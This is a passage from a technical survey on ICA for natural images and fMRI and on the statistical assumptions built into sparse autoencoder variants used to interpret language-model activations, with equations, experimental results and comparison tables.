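The assumed density can be wrong in its details. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, report that InfoMax repeatedly separated heavy-tailed sources such as speech without knowing their exact distributions, though they could not say exactly when it would fail. An error about the sign of the kurtosis is much worse. If two sources with excess kurtoses $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are rotated by $\theta$, the kurtoses of the outputs add up to

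$$(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)(\kappa_1+\kappa_2).$$

The first factor is 1 when the sources are separate and ½ at 45 degrees, where each output is an equal mixture of both. A search for high kurtosis finds the sources if $\kappa_1+\kappa_2$ is positive. If the sum is negative, the same search returns the equal mixtures, the worst possible answer. InfoMax uses $\log\cosh$ instead of kurtosis but can fail in the same way. The cubic version of FastICA, the other popular algorithm, accepts kurtosis of either sign but has trouble when the kurtosis is close to zero.

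### Edges from photographs

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. Horace Barlow suggested that they do so because edges are "suspicious coincidences" among pixels, so a visual system that made its cells' outputs as independent as possible would end up with edge detectors. Decorrelation alone cannot test this idea, because many sets of filters decorrelate an image patch. For example, PCA gives waves that extend across the whole patch, while whitening with $S^{-1/2}$ gives small spots centred on single pixels.

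Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried sparsity instead. They described each image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ and minimised

$$\Big\|I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i/\sigma),$$

where $S$ was one of several costs, including the absolute value and $\log(1+x^2)$. This is essentially the SAE loss, except that a numerical search finds the coefficients for each patch and there is no encoder. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns became small, oriented edges at a range of scales, and the different costs gave similar results.

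The coefficients of the learned patterns had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for the random patterns at the start of training. Only the increase reflects learning, because the penalty pushes coefficients toward zero whatever the patterns are. Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images made from sparse pixels, gratings or overlapping wavelets, and it recovered the right components each time. As a control for PCA, they randomised the phases of the photographs, which destroys edges but keeps the strength of each spatial frequency. PCA returned components that looked identical to those from the original photographs.

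Bell and Sejnowski applied InfoMax to 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves. Most of the 144 filters again looked like edges, but one was for overall brightness and some were small checkerboards. The results were qualitatively similar when they started from random filters and when they didn't whiten the data.

The edges looked like a discovery because neither objective refers to edges or the brain, neither team trained on recordings of cells, and Barlow had made his prediction beforehand. By 2005 the result was secure enough for Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer to use ICA to predict what cells in the next visual area might do, in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*.

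The match with real cells was good but imperfect. Olshausen and Field's patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a narrower band of spatial frequencies. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites a later comparison by Ringach, who found important differences between ICA components and simple cells in macaques. Because several objectives produce similar edges, the match also can't show which objective the brain follows, if any.

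### How much dependence the edges remove

Barlow's explanation makes a further prediction. If cells detect edges because doing so makes their outputs independent, then edge filters should remove much more dependence than other decorrelating filters. The relevant quantity is the multi-information,

$$\sum_j H(y_j) - H(y),$$

which is zero only if the outputs $y_j$ are independent. The joint entropy $H(y)$ is very hard to estimate, but it is the same for all linear filters that preserve volume. Comparing such filters therefore requires only the entropies of the individual outputs.

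*Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) made this comparison for patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. All the decorrelating filters came within 5% of each other, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2%. Other researchers had reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA on colour images, so *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) repeated the comparison on those images. It also refined the ICA filters to minimise the quantity being measured, which gave ICA its best chance of showing an advantage.

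| Reduction in multi-information, bits per component | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with raw pixels | 3.125 | 4.069 |
| Further gain from PCA | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| Further gain from ICA | 0.077 | 0.135 |
| ICA's further gain as a share of its total | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Random whitening filters have no visible edges, yet they achieve about 97% of what ICA achieves. PCA also compressed images better than ICA. For the same reconstruction error, it needed up to one bit less per component than ICA did with filters scaled for the task.

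A two-parameter model explains why the gain is so small. It assumes that the density of a whitened patch depends only on its distance from the origin, so all rotations of the filters fit equally well. On grey images, it improved on random whitening by 0.287 bits per component, compared with 0.088 for ICA, although ICA had 1,128 rotation angles to adjust. High- and low-contrast patches lie at different distances from the origin, so much of the non-Gaussianity in photographs appears in every direction, as Diaconis and Freedman's analysis implies.

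Eichhorn and colleagues also tested independence directly. They shuffled each ICA coefficient's values across the patches, which keeps its histogram but destroys any dependence between coefficients. Random projections of the real data had sharp peaks and heavy tails, whereas those of the shuffled data were nearly Gaussian. Shuffling would not have made this difference if the coefficients had been independent.

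The edges are nonetheless a real property of photographs. If the data formed a perfectly spherical cloud, edges would score no better under ICA than any other filters, yet ICA reliably finds them in photographs. The departure from spherical symmetry is consistent enough to determine the filters but accounts for very little of the dependence. Eichhorn and colleagues considered whether a gain below 5% might still matter, since small statistical differences can change how a texture looks. But patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural than those from random whitening. Their preliminary work suggested that orientation adds about two percentage points once a model also adjusts for contrast. They concluded that photographs may contain substantial higher-order dependence, but that linear edge filters capture little of it.

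### Boxes and checkerboards

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In the usual form of ICA for fMRI, each source is a map over the voxels, and the mixing matrix contains each map's time course. The physiology does not require these maps to be independent, but researchers often argued that sparse maps are nearly so. If two maps are each active in 1% of voxels, independence requires them to overlap in only 0.01% of voxels, so two maps with no overlap are nearly independent.

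Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that ICA succeeded because of sparsity rather than independence. They simulated two maps of 100 by 100 voxels, each with a rectangular active box, one covering 15% of its map and the other 20%. Voxel values were drawn from logistic distributions centered around 2 in the boxes and around $-1$ in the background. The maps were independent when the boxes overlapped on exactly 3% of the map, since $0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$. The team mixed the maps and tried to recover them with InfoMax and FastICA.

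| Position of the boxes | Spread of active values | Independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% overlap | Same as background | Yes | Both succeed |
| 3% overlap | Half the background | Yes | Both fail |
| No overlap | Same as background | No | Both succeed |
| No overlap | Half the background | No | Both succeed |

With the narrower active values, both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones. Daubechies and colleagues then moved one box in small steps, repeated the test with boxes of other sizes, and found that size mattered much more than independence. Both algorithms succeeded at every position when the boxes covered 4% and 5% of the map, even when the overlap was large. With bigger boxes, FastICA did best at the independent position, while InfoMax succeeded only when the boxes barely overlapped.

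They also tested this with brain scans. Three people watched flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disc. A 40-degree overlap makes the wedges independent within the disc, because each then covers a third of the disc and a third of the other wedge. Scans with one wedge at a time showed which voxels each wedge activated. When the analysis covered only the part of the brain that responded to the disc, the independent arrangement gave at best a slight advantage. Including more of the brain made the active areas a smaller share of the voxels, and the recovered maps improved in most cases.

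### The reply

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of the source, because an ICA source is the whole map, including the background. When the algorithms failed, this distribution had two peaks and a kurtosis close to a Gaussian's, which neither algorithm was designed to handle.

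They drew new sources with the same distributions but made them independent in every case, and used many random mixing matrices instead of one. They measured errors with an index that is 0 for perfect separation and 1 for equal mixtures, and counted values below 0.1 as good. The algorithms they compared included a version of InfoMax for light-tailed sources and ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that handles both light-tailed and heavy-tailed sources.

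| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax | InfoMax for light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA and standard InfoMax did best with the very large boxes, which are the least sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. This is strong evidence that the two algorithms do not prefer sparsity in that sense. But that definition treats the background as zero. According to the formulas for the sources, kurtosis is highest when the box fills about 95% of the map. Such a map is almost uniform, so it is sparse if the active level is treated as zero instead. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the choice of zero.

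The small boxes are even weaker evidence for the original claim. The logistic background alone has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, and adding a 4% box lowers it to about 0.9. With a Gaussian background, the same map would have an excess kurtosis of about $-0.1$. The algorithms probably succeeded on small boxes because about 95% of each map was independent, heavy-tailed noise, not because the active region was small.

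The two teams also disagreed about an example with no boxes. Daubechies and colleagues used Gaussian values to generate points that lay mostly along one of two directions, and both algorithms found the directions. They credited sparsity, since ICA can't separate Gaussian sources. Calhoun and colleagues correctly pointed out that the sources were not Gaussian. Along either direction, the values had a standard deviation of 1 for some points and 0.1 for the rest, and this mixture had an excess kurtosis above 3. But the example does show that ICA can recover dependent sources, since a large value along one direction usually meant a small value along the other.

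The checkerboard experiment has a similar confound. A clean on-off map that covers a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of $-1.5$, the wrong sign for standard InfoMax. Adding inactive voxels raises the kurtosis and eventually makes it positive. Better maps from a larger region could therefore reflect sparsity, a closer match with the assumed distribution, or more voxels.

Both sides accept that a fixed contrast function can fail on independent sources and succeed on dependent ones, and Calhoun and colleagues call sparsity a reasonable goal for new methods. They disagree about more flexible algorithms. Daubechies and colleagues tried one that learns the source distributions, and it recovered the independent boxes but did poorly on their scans. Calhoun and colleagues objected that Daubechies and colleagues had published no evidence for the poor results, and cited later work in which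 flexible algorithms outperformed InfoMax and FastICA on fMRI.

Calhoun and colleagues showed that the simulations do not establish a preference for sparsity over independence. Their own simulations used only independent sources, so they can't show how the algorithms behave when brain maps depend on one another. Both teams' results fit a narrower account, in which standard InfoMax favors heavy-tailed sources and cubic FastICA favors sources whose kurtosis is far from zero. A brain map that is active in a few compact areas meets both criteria, whether or not it is independent of the other maps.

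### Repeated runs and other brains

ICA searches start from random filters and can stop at a local peak. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists this among the method's main practical problems, along with sensitivity to noise. Himberg and Hyvärinen's ICASSO software, released in 2003, addresses it by running ICA many times and grouping similar components from all the runs. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the absolute correlation between components $i$ and $j$, the stability of a cluster $C$ is

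$$I_q(C) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j\in C}\sigma_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in C,\ j\notin C}\sigma_{ij}.$$

A value near 1 means that the runs kept returning the same component and that it was distinct from the others. The analyst then reports the most central member of each cluster. The depression study *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms* extracted 75 components and checked their stability with 20 ICASSO runs.

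The meaning of a component's stability depends on what changes between runs. If only the starting filters change, ICASSO can expose local peaks, but a false component caused by one extreme data point may appear in every run. ICASSO can also resample the data with replacement. Each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting any given point, so a component that depends on a single point should disappear from many runs.

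A stricter test is whether a component recurs in other people or in another session, because random noise in one scan will not repeat in the next. Hyvärinen proposed a formal version in 2011. Its null model assumes that whitening worked but that ICA then chose a random rotation for each person. Two random directions in 75 dimensions have a typical correlation of about 0.12, but comparing 75 components from one person with 75 from another gives 5,625 pairs, and the best match would reach about 0.4 by chance. A match well above that is evidence of shared structure. The test requires running ICA separately for each person. Many group studies pool everyone's data first, so their individual maps are similar partly because of the pooling.

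Recurrence still doesn't show that a component is a brain network or that ICA separated it correctly. Heartbeat, breathing and head movement occur in every scan and can produce similar components in everyone. A wrong assumption in the algorithm also affects every run. In Calhoun and colleagues' test with large boxes, standard InfoMax returned nearly equal mixtures every time across 100 sets of sources and mixing matrices, with an average error of 0.92 and a reported spread of only 0.0005. FastICA was much more accurate, with an error of 0.31, but its spread was 0.08, so judging by stability alone would have favoured the worse result.

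Real scans gave a similar result. Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Haxby and colleagues in which people looked at faces, houses, cats and five other categories of image. A conventional analysis that used the timing of the images could identify the category from brain activity 96% of the time. InfoMax and FastICA, applied to the original scans, consistently found one component that followed the task as a whole and none for the individual categories. Joining several scans did not separate the categories either. The team then used the record of what people had seen to group the data by category, and ran ICA on each group. These maps identified the category 89% of the time with InfoMax and 82% with FastICA.

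## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about a network?

The fMRI dispute turned on an assumption hidden in ICA's contrast function. Sparse autoencoders make several such assumptions, and most of them can be read from the equations. In the basic version, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) set out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE turns an activation $h$ into coefficients $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

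$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^\top(h-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2$ plus the L1 penalty $\lambda\sum_i z_i$, while keeping every direction $d_i$ at length one. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every coefficient and doubling every direction.

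An SAE's assumptions about a network are the conditions under which minimising this loss would find the network's features. If an assumption is false, minimising the loss might not find them.

### The loss as a statistical model

Suppose that each activation is a sum of feature directions plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Suppose also that the coefficients are independent and that each has a density proportional to $e^{-\beta z}$ for $z \ge 0$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation satisfies

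$$-\log p(z\mid h) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\beta\sum_i z_i+\text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$, so a low loss means a probable code. The prior on each activation is the positive half of a Laplace distribution. Its density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so weak activations are more probable than strong ones. Yet a number drawn from it is almost never exactly zero. An SAE's code contains zeros because the most probable value of an activation is often zero. A feature that is off on 99% of tokens and strong on the rest fits this prior badly.

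Squared error treats a mistake of a given size as equally bad in every direction, whatever the next layer does with that direction. Leaving out a direction that holds 1% of the variance adds at most 1% of the variance to the error. In *Priors in Time* (2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, a variant described below, on Google's Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs left 22% of the variance in the model's activations on web text unexplained. An SAE could do that well while discarding every truth direction that holds 1% of the variance or less. Whitening the activations before training would give every direction equal variance, and would usually lead to a different dictionary.

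The decoder adds its directions together, so a feature must contribute the same vector whatever else is active, and twice that vector when it is twice as strong. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) formally states this assumption, together with superposition and sparsity, as the linear representation hypothesis. Most SAEs also require the coefficients to be nonnegative, so if a network stored warm and cold as opposite ends of one direction, such an SAE would need two latents to represent them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether opposite polarities should need separate latents.

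### Shrinkage in one dimension

Take a single feature of strength $g$ and a latent that already points in the right direction. The SAE has to choose the coefficient $a$ that minimises

$$(g-a)^2+\lambda a.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = g-\lambda/2$, or $a=0$ if $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $g=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the SAE assigns the feature a strength of one half, although $a=1$ would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This effect, called shrinkage, lowers every active latent by the same amount and makes weak features disappear.

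The same calculation shows which features are worth a latent. Without one, the loss is $g^2$ each time the feature is on. With one, it is $\lambda g-\lambda^2/4$. For a rare feature that is on with probability $p$ and doesn't overlap with others, the average saving is

$$p\,(g-\lambda/2)^2.$$

Representing a feature that is ten times rarer improves the SAE objective by a tenth as much. Maximizing kurtosis instead favors rarer features, because a rare feature that is active with probability $p$ has an excess kurtosis of about $1/p$. Both objectives lead to directions with heavy tails, but an SAE with too few latents would keep the common features and drop the rare ones.

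Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on each layer of Pythia-70M. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, 512, and uses a penalty coefficient of 0.002, so the formula predicts that each active latent loses about 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations. The formula also implies that shrinkage doesn't depend on a feature's frequency. But when they retrained the decoder without the penalty, the correction for each latent had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of its frequency, so latents in a real SAE evidently don't behave like isolated ones.

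Retraining the decoder reduced the squared error by only 9% and recovered 24% of the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions. So most of the error had other causes or came from parts of the SAE that this correction could not fix. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the penalty can also distort the directions an SAE learns, and rescaling does not correct this.

### What the variants change

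Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced shrinkage with a gated SAE, which splits the basic encoder's work into two parts. One part selects which latents are active and the other estimates their strength, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. When the two parts share their directions, the encoder amounts to a JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero.

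*Jumping Ahead* (2024) penalizes L0 directly in its JumpReLU SAE, using an approximate gradient for training. Each active latent now adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its strength. In one dimension, the loss is $\lambda$ if the latent activates at the feature's full strength $g$ and $g^2$ if it stays off. The SAE therefore keeps the feature at full strength when $g>\sqrt\lambda$ and drops it when $g<\sqrt\lambda$, which eliminates shrinkage but still loses weak features.

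TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep only the $k$ largest latent values on each token, an older design that *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) took up. During training, *BatchTopK* keeps an average of $k$ values per token across a batch, so one token can use more latents than another. At inference, one threshold shared by all latents can replace this selection, which makes the encoder a JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead. They add up the reconstruction errors of a series of nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first $m$ latents for a different $m$, so the earliest latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest.

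| Variant | How it limits or organises activity | Data that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Charges for total strength | Weak activations are more common than strong ones |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Charges a fixed price per active latent | Features are clearly on or off |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest values on each token | Every token needs the same number of latents |
| BatchTopK | Keeps $k$ values per token on average | Tokens differ in how many latents they need |
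| Matryoshka | Makes nested dictionaries reconstruct the data | Features range from general to specific |

The value of $k$ is an assumption too, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 known features in eight dimensions. With $k=4$, TopK SAEs recovered all of the feature directions. With $k=13$, their reconstruction error was about one thirty-fourth as large, but they recovered only 11% of the directions on average. Eight independent directions can already describe any point in eight dimensions, so allowing 13 active latents hardly restricts the solution. Bal also kept the active latents fixed and refitted their strengths. This raised the strengths by 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty but changed them by only 0.05% in a TopK SAE, as the one-dimensional calculation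 would suggest.

### The regions where a latent can fire

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, found a further assumption in the encoder. An encoder first computes a list of scores, $u = W^\top h+b$, and then applies a nonlinearity. For ReLU and TopK, this second step is a projection in the geometric sense, meaning that it returns the closest point in some set $S$:

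$$z = \arg\min_{s\in S}\|s-u\|_2^2.$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all lists of nonnegative numbers. The closest nonnegative number to $-3$ is 0 and the closest to 2 is 2, which is what ReLU returns. For TopK, the lists in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. Setting a score $u_i$ to zero adds $u_i^2$ to the squared distance, so the closest list keeps the $k$ largest positive scores. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function and is not a single projection of this kind.

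The nonlinearity determines the shape of the region where a latent is active. With ReLU, latent $i$ is active when $w_i^\top h+b_i>0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. With TopK, the latent's pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest. If the offsets are zero, doubling $h$ doesn't change which of $w_i^\top h$ and $w_j^\top h$ is larger, so the regions are wedges that spread out from the origin.

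For a latent to fire for only one concept, the region where it fires must contain all the activations with that concept and exclude the rest. This is possible for a ReLU or JumpReLU latent only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else, and for a TopK latent only if the concept occupies its own range of angles. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that have the same intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions in which a concept varies).

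Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some of them closer to the origin and surrounded by others. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on all of a concept's points and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that no line could separate. A latent that fires on the right cluster and two others of equal size would score 0.5. TopK latents had middling scores on both kinds of cluster.

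A second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK brought the error for a cluster below 20% only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

The team also designed an SAE for data with both properties. SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) scores each of a set of learned points, or prototypes, by its negative squared distance from the activation. It then replaces the scores with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that add up to one, and this list is the code. Scores of $0$, $-0.4$ and $-2$ become $0.7$, $0.3$ and $0$. If the second prototype were further away, with a score of $-1.5$, the code would be $1$, $0$ and $0$. The number of active latents therefore varies with the input, and each latent responds to a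 limited neighbourhood instead of half the space. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane.

Two tests used trained networks. The first used a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The second used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, with ten classes of photograph as the concepts. SpaDE's latents were the most selective in both, with perfect scores for every part of speech and a few image classes, including tench and French horn.

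These results show that the encoder affects which concepts get their own latent. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE's assumption suits networks in general. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts in the tests were mutually exclusive classes, and a method that looks for neighbourhoods should do well when each class forms a cluster. In superposition, by contrast, several features are present at once. SpaDE's coefficients always add up to one, so they can't all double when every feature becomes twice as strong. SpaDE can also split one cluster among several specialised latents.

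A concept without its own latent may still be recoverable from a combination of latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible with ReLU. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. One latent can separate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of all the other points. Requiring several latents to be active at once can separate the concept as long as its hull contains none of the other points. In a simulation with a concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and a combination of seven reached 0.89. Such a combination still can't separate a concept that forms a ring around another, because the ring's hull contains the other concept.

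The same geometry can create a hierarchy that isn't in the data. Zhang and colleagues arranged overlapping clusters without any parent–child relations. For each cluster, they looked at the region where all the latents shared by its points were active. The regions for inner clusters contained 92% to 95% of the points in their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters contained 70% to 73% of the points in their inner neighbours. A flat boundary that puts an inner cluster on its active side often puts the clusters further out on that side too. Someone who saw only the latents might mistake the inner cluster for a general category and the outer one for a special case of it.

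### Hierarchies and residuals

Some hierarchies do seem to be in the network. Costa and colleagues build on evidence that language models represent a general concept at right angles to the distinctions within it, while concepts on the same level may overlap, a pattern they call conditional orthogonality. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses the direction with the largest overlap with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the residual.

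The order can change which directions are selected. Suppose the dictionary contains $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0.8,0.6)$ and $d_3=(0,1)$, and the activation is $4d_1+d_3=(4,1)$. The overlaps are 4, 3.8 and 1, so a TopK encoder that uses the same directions with $k=2$ would select $d_1$ and $d_2$. Matching pursuit also selects $d_1$ first, but the residual is then $(0,1)$. Its overlap is 0.6 with $d_2$ and 1 with $d_3$, so the second step correctly selects $d_3$.

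Costa and colleagues tested several SAEs on 20 artificial concepts, 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs confused children with their parents, a problem called absorption. Matryoshka SAEs separated parents from children but made siblings point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but did worse when they overlapped heavily.

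On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs at the same L0. This isn't direct evidence of a hierarchy, because searching in several steps improves encoding for many kinds of dictionary. Nelson and colleagues had already found that refining codes gave large gains on artificial data with random directions. The dictionary it learned was more distinctive, because its directions overlapped more than those in other SAEs, while the ones it selected together overlapped less. Many uniqueness guarantees require low coherence across the whole dictionary, which would rule out this arrangement.

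The choice of encoder also changed what the SAEs seemed to reveal about CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The latents of standard SAEs responded mostly to images or mostly to text, while many latents of matching-pursuit SAEs responded to both. An analyst using a standard SAE could conclude that CLIP represents images and text separately, while an analyst using matching pursuit on the same activations could conclude that it has many concepts shared between them.

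### Concepts on curves

Days of the week form a cycle, and temperatures form a continuous range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that varied only in the day, year, colour or temperature, and found that the activations lay along curves and curved surfaces (manifolds). Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" points toward "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. This shows that an activation's position affects the predictions, but it does not by itself show that the curve between the two points matters.

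An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can capture the whole manifold with a few latents that together span the space around it, or it can tile it, giving each latent a small stretch. Take a circle of radius one centred on the origin. Three latents at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct every point on it. (Two cannot, because their coefficients can't be negative.) Seven evenly spaced latents can do it as well. With $m$ latents and two neighbours active at a time, the average L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$, is

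$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m},$$

which is 1.65 for three latents and 1.07 for seven. Both reconstructions can be perfect, but the L1 loss favours cutting the circle into more pieces. If the data consist of seven separate days, an L0 penalty leads to the same choice, since one latent per day means that only one is active at a time.

Bhalla and colleagues first mixed 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs captured them best with $k$ near 4. A smaller $k$ broke the shapes up, and a larger $k$ spread each shape over many redundant latents, which the team calls dilution.

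They then trained five types of SAE on Llama: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. None captured the manifolds compactly, even though the team kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others followed the decade. For days of the week, TopK latents divided the space into wedges, while L1 latents divided the same space with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts. The shape of these regions therefore comes at least partly from the encoder.

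The information is still there, spread over a group of latents. To find such groups, the team fitted a model of which latents tend to switch on together and which exclude each other:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i b_is_i\Big), \qquad s_i=\pm1.$$

Here $s_i$ indicates whether latent $i$ is active, $b_i$ accounts for how often it fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. Neighbouring tiles can have strong negative links even if their directions are not similar. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

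### Tokens in order

Text has an order, but the SAE loss ignores it. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and in the Bayesian reading a sum of penalties is a product of probabilities:

$$\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_t\|z_t\|_1\Big)=\prod_t\exp\big(-\beta\|z_t\|_1\big).$$

A sparse autoencoder's prior treats the codes of different tokens as independent and assumes the same level of sparsity throughout a document. Shuffling the tokens' activations would leave the loss unchanged. Lubana and colleagues found, however, that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, and that the number of dimensions in use grew as the text went on.

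Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Lubana and colleagues also split the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and compared the pattern of similarities in each part with the pattern in the codes, where a score of 1 means the patterns are the same. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow part and 0.54 on the fast part. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the predicted code scored 0.75 on the slow part and the new code 0.75 on the fast part.

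The predicted code also grouped tokens by event in short stories, and it linked the right words in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. But a code built from earlier tokens will tend to change slowly whatever the network does with that information, so some of this structure comes from the method. The criticism of ordinary SAEs is also limited, because an independent prior lets a latent stay on for a whole paragraph if that improves the reconstruction, though it doesn't reward this. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are other attempts to make SAEs use the order of tokens.

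### How far superposition justifies sparsity

An SAE has to make assumptions, because without restrictions infinitely many dictionaries fit the same activations. The question is whether there is a reason independent of SAEs to choose sparsity.

Bal studied superposition, in which features share dimensions, by repeating the experiments of *Toy Models of Superposition* with networks that had 20 dimensions to store their inputs. When there were 40 features and all were always on, none shared a dimension. When each was off 30% of the time, 74% of them shared, and when each was off 80% of the time, all of them did. With only 20 features, none shared once training had finished, although 82% of the rarest features falsely appeared to in runs that stopped too early. These networks had no SAE or sparsity penalty, so the benefit of sharing came from the task.

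The superposition argument supports assuming sparsity for features that share dimensions. It gives much less support for features that are always on, which didn't share dimensions in the toy networks. An SAE penalizes such a feature on every token or uses one of its $k$ places for it, even if the network gives the feature its own dimension. The SAE also adds assumptions that superposition doesn't imply: an exponential distribution of feature strengths, a fixed number of active features and flat boundaries. The toy networks can't show that language models have sparse features, because the experimenters generated sparse, independent inputs.

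Superposition doesn't require each feature to be a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of points from a few manifolds, out of many that could be present. This keeps the main idea of superposition but applies sparsity to whole groups of directions. Describing five active circles takes at least ten numbers, and a penalty that counts latents doesn't distinguish them from ten unrelated features. Other researchers doubt that sparsity is the right starting point for some networks. CRISP, a research group at Harvard, has proposed that DINOv2 forms its activations as weighted averages of typical examples instead of purely sparse sums.

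Rajamanoharan and colleagues defend SAEs without relying on superposition. They argue that a sparse description that is faithful and that people can interpret would be useful for understanding and changing a model, even if the model also computes in ways the description misses. This is a reasonable case for SAEs as tools, but it leaves out the claim that the latents are the network's own features.

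## Which features does a sparsity objective split, merge or miss?

A sparse autoencoder can return the wrong latents because its training stopped too early or got stuck, and better training fixes these errors. But sometimes the wrong latents score higher on the objective than the right ones, in which case better training makes the errors worse. This can happen even if the network's features are sparse, linear and perpendicular to one another.

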